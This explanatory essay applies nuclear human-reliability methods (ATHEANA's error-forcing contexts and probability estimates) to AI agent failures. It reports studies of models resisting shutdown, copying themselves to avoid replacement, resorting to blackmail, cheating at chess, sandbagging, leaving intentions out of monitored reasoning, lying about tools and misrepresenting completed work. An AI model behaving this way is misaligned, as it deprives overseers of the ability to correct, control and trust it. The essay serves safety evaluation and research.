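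The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. A Palisade researcher has since said that the behaviour comes largely from a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade never claimed the models wanted to survive. They still disagree about whether the strongest instruction reliably works, and it isn't obvious how worrying a drive to complete tasks is. A critic commenting on the DeepMind post argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being stopped, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step an agent might take for that reason. The DeepMind side replied that a goal the model takes from its instructions is easier to control than one it brings to every situation, because the instructions can also include an overriding rule.

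Grok 4's behavior supports both positions, since it ignored two fairly clear rules and then mostly obeyed a stronger one. But assigned tasks can't explain everything. In Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, most models still resorted to blackmail when given no explicit goal.

### Ruling out plain obedience

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

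Attempts to teach apes language began with striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. He also asked whether the apes had simply learned that signing frantically brought food sooner.

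Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research repeats these mistakes. It relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that assumes models have beliefs and intentions. The missing controls matter most for testing motives. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. Models that were simply following instructions would do the same, so the study can't rule out that explanation.

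Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) raises the same objection to a story that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told in a 2025 lecture. In the story, researchers told a chatbot that they would replace it, and it copied itself to another server. Hinton took this to show that the chatbot didn't want to be shut down. According to the magazine, the transcripts show that a person had told the chatbot to care about its goal. The obvious control is to repeat the test without that instruction.

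Summerfield and colleagues also suggest changing the cover story while keeping the structure of the conflict. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but then learns that another is better. If it wavers between the desserts as often as a comparable model wavers between finishing its problems and shutting down, the conflict explains the wavering without any added effect from the threat of shutdown. If models resist shutdown more often than they waver over desserts, the effect of shutdown itself needs explaining.

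This control could show that a finding has an innocent cause, but not that the behaviour is harmless. Rajamanoharan and Nanda regard the shutdown result as evidence of accident risk, where unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. Such an accident is worth finding in a search for error-forcing contexts.

A loose definition of the action can also make a comparison unreliable. In a study of models playing chess against a much stronger program, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, although such moves may just be bad ones.

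The shutdown studies partly meet the criticism, because they vary the instructions and report a rate for each version. The objection to mental language is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells the audience little about how he behaves off stage. But an agent with access to real email can do harm whatever role it is playing. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a lasting motive from one scenario, but a weaker reason to expect good behaviour in deployment.

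### What written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the DeepMind team explained the shutdown result by reading that reasoning. Researchers can test whether such reasoning is "faithful", meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models rely on their written reasoning by altering it, for example by adding a mistake, and checking whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on what it wrote. Models relied heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

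Other researchers give a model a hint about the right answer, keep the cases where the hint changes its choice, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Summerfield and colleagues report that the reasoning mentioned it in only 20–30% of these cases, but elsewhere in the same paper they give 20–30% as the share that failed to mention it.

Models trained to reason at length seem to do better. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three such models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than ordinary models did. The study used artificial tasks and measured only this aspect of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found reasoning models more faithful, but not entirely so. One sign of unfaithfulness it describes is a model that gives the same answer to two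 logically contradictory questions and justifies it with different reasoning each time.

A model can also mislead readers without writing anything false. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability". A model may appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors. Training can make this worse. Summerfield and colleagues cite evidence that models whose reasoning was monitored to prevent cheating learned to leave their intentions out of that reasoning.

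Written reasoning is therefore a good source of explanations to test but can't confirm them. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent writes, "orders_test is a disposable copy, so I can delete it." An analyst could replace this with "I have not checked whether orders_test is in use" and let the run continue. If the agent deletes the database just as often, the stated belief probably didn't lead to the deletion. If it stops to check, the belief probably mattered, though the analyst's sentence may also have worked as a reminder. A neutral edit of similar length would help rule that out.

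### Systematic and random failure

Some failures may have no consistent reason behind them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run each question many times, usually at least 30, to separate a model's consistent errors (bias) from its variable ones (variance). Their main measure is

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error,

with both totals taken over all the questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

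In their programming tasks, each run scores 1 for every automatic check that the agent's program passes and 0 for every check it fails, and the error is the average squared distance from a perfect score. If the agent passes a check with probability p, the error on it is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence for that check, which is the variance divided by the error, is therefore p. Across many checks, error-incoherence is low if the failures are concentrated in a few checks and high if they are spread thinly.

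The same arithmetic gives rare unsafe actions a high error-incoherence score. Suppose an agent deletes a live database in 10% of runs in a misleading context and never in the nominal scenario. Its error-incoherence in that context is 0.9, even if it has the same false belief each time. The context is still clearly error-forcing, so a high score doesn't rule out a consistent cause for the errors.

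Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning had less consistent errors, with about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though the trend was noisy. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time to a question about being disconnected.

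The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. An important exception is models trained towards the wrong objective, where they worry that consistent error would dominate. They believe their own tasks involved no serious problem of this kind.

RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that consistency stayed the same or increased in most of the experiments on model size. He also objected that the measure of incoherence gives only a proportion, so a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent. That result would be little evidence of whether the model would pursue a harmful goal. A commenter added that a player who randomises on purpose, as the best strategy in some games requires, would also look incoherent.

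Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that consistent scheming by a model would show up as bias. He said the finding about longer tasks was extremely robust, while the relation with model size was complex. He also apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team revised. A member of the team accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency".

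*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* challenges the finding about longer reasoning. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long argument can make more of them plausible. Errors would then vary more after long reasoning with any model, because of the questions themselves. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't remove this problem. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

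The shutdown runs show that an agent can act differently from run to run for the same reason. When Gemini had an advance warning and still didn't comply, its actions varied, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda report that each time it wrote that it had to complete its task or avoid losing its progress. An analyst who compared only the actions would see no pattern, and might miss that one change to the instructions could stop them all.

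### When the model suspects a test

Changing one feature of a context may also change how much it looks like a test. For example, clarifying an instruction might stop the unsafe action by correcting a misreading or by making the scenario look less like a trick.

This may have happened in the shutdown experiments. Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge. Among the runs where Gemini didn't comply, this possibility came up in 33% with the original instructions and in 89% with the advance warning. The DeepMind team compares Gemini to someone in an escape room who hears that taking the key will end the game early. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro itself to classify the reasoning, and people checked a sample.

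Far fewer runs failed with the warning, which is why the percentages make it seem to increase suspicion. Of 1,000 runs, failures in which Gemini wondered about the challenge fell from about 310 to about 140, while failures without any such thought fell from about 620 to about 20. So the warning eliminated nearly all the failures that showed no sign of suspicion, and most of the remaining failures may come from treating the notice as a puzzle. But wondering about a test doesn't prove that the thought caused the failure, and a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

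How often a model seems to suspect a test also depends on how researchers measure suspicion. Some show the model a transcript and ask whether the conversation was an evaluation, which models answer better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that this only shows an ability to sort transcripts, which a model might have without recognising that its own situation is a test. Counting the suspicions a model raises unprompted avoids this objection but gives only a lower limit. Models rarely raised such suspicions in Lim and Neo's continuations of real work sessions.

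Researchers can also try to change a model's awareness of being tested directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) sets out a way to do this in six open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. The researchers give each model evaluations and natural conversations, and find a direction in its internal activity that separates the two. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activity while the model responds should raise its awareness, and subtracting it should lower it. A separate model judges whether the responses mention being tested.

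An analyst could use this tool to repeat all four versions of a two-by-two experiment while reducing the model's awareness of being tested. If the unsafe action becomes rarer, the model may have been playing along with what it took to be a test. If it becomes more common, the model may have been behaving well because it thought someone was watching. The more realistic audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that both happen, since GPT-5.5 stopped taking drastic action in them while Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse. But those audits also changed the scenarios, so reduced awareness may not be the only cause of these differences.

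The direction may also represent more than awareness of being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that models sometimes misbehave in tests to give researchers what they seem to expect. In its experiments on the model GPT-OSS-20b, strengthening features linked to sycophancy, the habit of pleasing people, raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. Models trained to be more sycophantic also seemed better at noticing signs of a test.

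If awareness and eagerness to please are linked in this way, reducing one may also reduce the other. If the model then took the unsafe action less often, an analyst couldn't tell which reduction was responsible. The analyst could separate the two by varying what the researchers appear to want. One version of the scenario would hint that they want the model to resist, and another that they want it to comply. A model that is eager to please should follow the hint, while a model that is protecting its goal should resist about equally often in both versions.

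## Estimating how often the wrong action will occur

ATHEANA's last steps combine two probabilities for each context: the chance that it arises, and the chance that people act wrongly once it has. For an accident scenario S, the NRC's 2007 guide gives

P(failure | S) = the sum, over all contexts C and unsafe actions U, of P(C | S) × P(U | C, S).

"Failure" means the human failure event, and the contexts include the nominal one. In the guide's feed-and-bleed example, the nominal context occurs in nine cases in ten, and the harder one, which has many extra faults and alarms, occurs in the rest.

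| Context | Share of cases | Crew fails to start | Crew stops too early | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.009 + 0.00009 |
| Many extra faults and alarms | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.001 |

The total is 0.02009, or about 2%. The harder context arises one time in ten but accounts for slightly more than half of it.

Adding the probabilities of the two actions assumes that they rarely coincide. If they were independent, the chance of at least one in the harder context would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.99), or 0.109, so the sum of 0.11 is close enough. But if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, the sum would be 1.1, which is impossible. The contexts must not overlap either, because an analyst who listed "ice on the roof" and "slow crew" as separate contexts would count icy nights with a slow crew twice.

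### When a rare context dominates

The guide's feedwater example shows how much an analyst can miss by considering only the nominal context. Both feedwater supplies fail 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, and the nominal error probability of 0.005 brings the whole sequence to 5 × 10⁻⁸. Now suppose that distracting alarms occur in half of these accidents and that a quarter of the crews are slow and methodical. The two coincide in 12.5% of cases, and the guide gives the crew a 0.3 probability of failure when they do. That context alone contributes

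0.1 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.125 × 0.3 = 3.75 × 10⁻⁷ a year,

or seven and a half times the nominal estimate. If the nominal figure holds for the other 87.5% of cases, the total is about 4.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the harder context supplies about 90% of it.

A short calculation shows when this happens. Let p be the share of cases in the harder context, h the error probability there, and n the error probability in the nominal context. The harder context contributes more than the nominal one when p × h > (1 − p) × n, that is, when

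h / n > (1 − p) / p.

For a context that covers 5% of cases, h must be more than 19 times n, and for one that covers 12.5%, it must be more than 7 times n. In the feedwater example, h is 60 times n.

Since h can't exceed 1, the harder context can dominate only if p is greater than n / (1 + n), which is roughly n when n is small. If crews fail 0.5% of the time in the nominal context, the harder context must cover about 0.5% of cases to dominate. If they fail 30% of the time, the harder context must cover about 23%. This fits the NRC's advice not to search for worse contexts when the probability of failure is already that high.

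The same condition means that rarer contexts can account for most of the errors when the operator is more reliable. Suppose an AI agent takes an unsafe action once in a million ordinary sessions. A context that arises once in 100,000 sessions would then account for most of its unsafe actions if the agent fails in that context more than about one time in ten.

### Asking experts for the probabilities

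Analysts can usually use equipment records and past events to estimate how often a context arises. In the guide's method, a panel of three to six people, which should include operators and trainers, estimates the human error probabilities. A facilitator, usually one of the analysts, gathers them in one room and explains the context and the unsafe action.

The facilitator asks for evidence before opinions. According to the guide, an operator asked for the chance that he might fail to start a needed pump will explain why he can't possibly fail. If the facilitator instead describes the situation, gives him a set of readings and asks "What will you do now?", the answer may be quite different. The facilitator writes all the evidence where everyone can see it, and asks each expert how difficult the action would be and why. Only then do the experts turn their answers into probabilities, using these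 calibration points:

| The crew is | Probability of failure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to fail | 1.0 | Every crew would fail |
| Likely to fail | 0.5 | 5 in 10 would fail |
| Infrequently going to fail | 0.1 | 1 in 10 would fail |
| Unlikely to fail | 0.01 | 1 in 100 would fail |
| Extremely unlikely to fail | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 would fail |

The experts can use values between these points, but little experience supports the lower ones. If a plant has six crews and each runs the scenario once, the trainer will probably see no failures whether the true probability is 0.01 (a 94% chance of no failures) or 0.001 (a 99% chance).

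Each expert first gives the highest value the probability could have, then the lowest, then the most likely. This order is meant to counter anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they consider. In experiments, people do this even when they know the number was random. The guide also warns about overconfidence, because ranges that people are 98% sure of miss the true value about half the time. Experts who haven't seen something happen in 20 years may conclude that it can't happen. The facilitator therefore tests each expert's range with imaginary bets, for example by asking whether the expert would rather bet that the true value lies inside the middle half of their distribution or outside it. The expert should have no preference, since the two should be equally likely.

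Finally, the group agrees on one distribution. The NRC admits that no way of combining the estimates is demonstrably correct. If three experts estimate 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.037 but the geometric mean is 0.01, so the choice of average changes the result almost fourfold.

The guide defends the approach by citing studies in which experienced meteorologists' probabilities closely matched what happened. But a panel estimating a rare error may never learn whether it was right, whereas meteorologists soon find out whether it rained. At Halden, the ATHEANA team's probabilities matched the crews' results poorly for the broken tube.

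The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had doubted the probabilities in 1999, when the draft method would still have taken them from an older technique called HEART. The committee objected that nobody had adapted HEART to ATHEANA. It accepted that expert judgement was unavoidable, but said the draft made no use of the extensive research on eliciting it, including work on earthquake risk. The 2007 procedure largely addresses these objections by replacing HEART with a structured panel and drawing on the earthquake work.

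The committee also thought that analysts could estimate how often plant conditions arise, but that the probabilities of performance-shaping factors would be much harder to evaluate. That doubt remains. A trainer can count the slow crews at a plant, but nobody has records of how often a crew is preoccupied with overcooling or a supervisor has stopped trusting a gauge.

### The two terms for an AI agent

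For an AI agent, repeated test runs replace the panel. If the disk-cleaning agent deletes the misnamed database in 300 of 1,000 runs, its deletion rate in that scenario is between about 27% and 33%, at 95% confidence. The figure applies to real use only if the agent behaves the same way there, and it may behave differently if it detects signs that it is being tested.

How often the context arises is much harder to establish. A failure rate from a staged test, such as those run by the UK AI Security Institute, applies only to the staged situation, so it doesn't show how often the agent will fail in deployment. If an agent fails in 30% of test runs, it will fail in 3 out of 10,000 deployment sessions if the context arises in one session in a thousand, but in only 3 out of 10 million if the context arises in one session in a million.

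The company's logs can help estimate how often the context occurs. If 12 of 400,000 logged sessions match it, its frequency is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and multiplying by the 0.3 probability of a wrong deletion in that context gives about one wrong deletion in 110,000 sessions. But the logs may not record the fact that makes the context dangerous, which is that the database is live. They would show a database called "orders_test" and no connections to it, because that is all the agent's tools reported. Someone would have to check such databases against the company's other records to find out how many are live.

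### Forecasting from the worst queries

Developers test a model on a few thousand queries, then users send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test what unwanted behaviour would appear across the larger number of queries. They start from each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This is P(U | C) again, with the query as the context. If the model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability is 0.001, although a single trial would almost certainly record a refusal.

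A behaviour that is unlikely on any single query can become likely over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The forecast uses only the queries with the highest probabilities. Let q(n) be the threshold such that one query in n has a probability at least that high. Jones and colleagues found that −log q(n) tends to follow a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n divides −log q(n) by about the same factor. In this example, which uses invented values, the factor is 2.

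| Number of queries, n | −log q(n) | q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.37 |

A tester with 1,000 queries can measure only the first two rows, and in both the typical worst query succeeds less than 2% of the time. Extending the pattern suggests the worst of 100,000 queries will succeed more than a third of the time. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

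The method was tested on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did so in 72%. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it.

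An experiment on misaligned actions is closer to the search for error-forcing contexts. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities. They asked it multiple-choice questions in which the bad answer was, for example, to avoid being taken offline. On average, the forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.05. The error was 0.14 where no instructions in the test set had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad answer. The second figure is more relevant because developers most need a forecast when testing has found nothing. A model's choice between two written answers may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

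The method assumes that test and deployed queries come from the same distribution, and that the worst test queries resemble milder versions of the worst deployed ones. If a wrong database name changes the agent's behaviour abruptly, the ten worst sessions with correct names may not reveal this.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a model in use can draw contexts from that use, in the proportions in which they arise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies estimates the whole sum in ATHEANA's formula without the need to list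 the contexts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. After each release, the researchers compared the forecasts with the rates in real use. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content on violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
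| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. One forecast, however, was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

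Many rates barely change between models, however, so an evaluator could predict them fairly well by assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, predictions from the replayed conversations were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate overall. They did better on larger changes, which matter more, and were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For disallowed content across three releases, they correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused problems before, correctly predicted 7.

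OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered in its summary, though Williams and colleagues explain that they revised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. They also corrected two errors in the comparison figures after seeing the results.

To find the source of the forecasting errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the mix of conversations were the same, any difference from its actual rates had to come mainly from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

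Simulation is harder for agents, because a tool's output can depend on files and services that have since changed. The researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using another model to simulate the tools' outputs. At first, a model comparing real and simulated endings mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulating model had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to services. For the disk-cleaning agent, a similar simulation would reproduce the incomplete connection list, but it would not reveal that the database was live.

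Contexts also become more or less common over time. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this variation. People may also use a more capable model in ways that don't appear in the old conversations.

OpenAI acknowledges that independent evaluators generally can't see real conversations, because they are private. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so public conversations are still useful for rough estimates of how a chat model behaves. The researchers didn't test whether this also works for agents.

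Even the private data can't reveal very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If people held 100 million conversations a day, it would still happen about ten times a day.

### Why the contexts found give only a floor

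After a directed search, analysts can add up how much each context they found contributes to the failure rate. Contexts they missed can only add to that sum, so if the estimates for the known contexts are right, the sum is a lower bound on the true failure rate.

Suppose a company estimates an agent's failure rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵ per session, based on the contexts it knows about. Another 0.1% of sessions fall in contexts nobody has found, where the agent fails 30% of the time. Those sessions add 0.001 × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the true rate is 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, seven times the estimate. In a million sessions, the company would expect 50 failures and get 350.

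ATHEANA's formula makes it easy to overlook contexts that analysts haven't found. The shares of all the contexts must add up to 1, so analysts assign the remainder to the nominal context. They therefore apply the nominal error probability to any context they haven't found, which is the most optimistic assumption available. ATHEANA has no equivalent of MERMOS's residual term.

Jones and colleagues point out that a search that optimises for bad behaviour may find cases too rare ever to occur in use, and may miss others by looking in the wrong place. Multiplying by the frequency of the context corrects the first error but not the second.

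To put an upper limit on the failure rate, analysts need a random sample of the sessions their search left out. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 500 of a million logged sessions involve deleting a database. Analysts replay all 500 and find 30 wrong deletions, then replay a random 500 of the other sessions and find no failures. The first group contributes 30 failures per million sessions. At 95% confidence, the failure rate in the other sessions could be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 per million. To reduce that limit to 30 per million, the analysts would have to replay about 100,000 of the other sessions without finding a failure.

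### Estimating the unseen cases

A random sample also contains information about what it has missed. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, says that the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

This works because a session whose kind appeared exactly once in a sample of N has no match among the other N − 1. The share of such sessions is therefore how often a session's kind would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. If kind k has probability pₖ, the expected share is the sum over all kinds of pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᴺ⁻¹. That is also the exact chance that a new session is of an unseen kind after N − 1 observations, and one more observation makes little difference when N is large.

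Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 random sessions and find 12 failures. Three causes account for nine of them, and each of the other three failures has its own cause. If successful sessions count as a single kind, the estimate is 3 / 10,000, so failures with causes nobody has yet seen should occur in about 3 of every 10,000 future sessions. The total failure rate is about 12 per 10,000, so fixing all six known causes would leave about a quarter of the failures.

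With only three such cases, the true figure could easily be a few times higher or lower. The estimate also depends on how the reviewers sort the failures. It rises to 12 per 10,000 if they treat every failure as a separate kind and falls to zero if they put all the failures under "poor judgement", so they should decide how to sort the failures before counting them. The estimate gives only the combined frequency of unseen failures, so it can't show whether one of them would delete a log file or the company's orders.

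Analysts can't apply this estimate to the output of a directed search, because the search doesn't find contexts in proportion to how often they arise, so the result would depend on the search method. An auditor model that keeps using one successful trick may find only one kind of failure, a hundred times over. The estimate would then be zero, however many contexts the model had missed. If an investigator model were trained to avoid repeating itself, nearly every kind of failure it found would appear only once, and the estimate would be close to 1.

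In the earlier example, 0.1% of sessions fell in contexts that nobody had found. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would include about ten of these sessions and about three failures, though reviewers could count the failures only if they recognised them.
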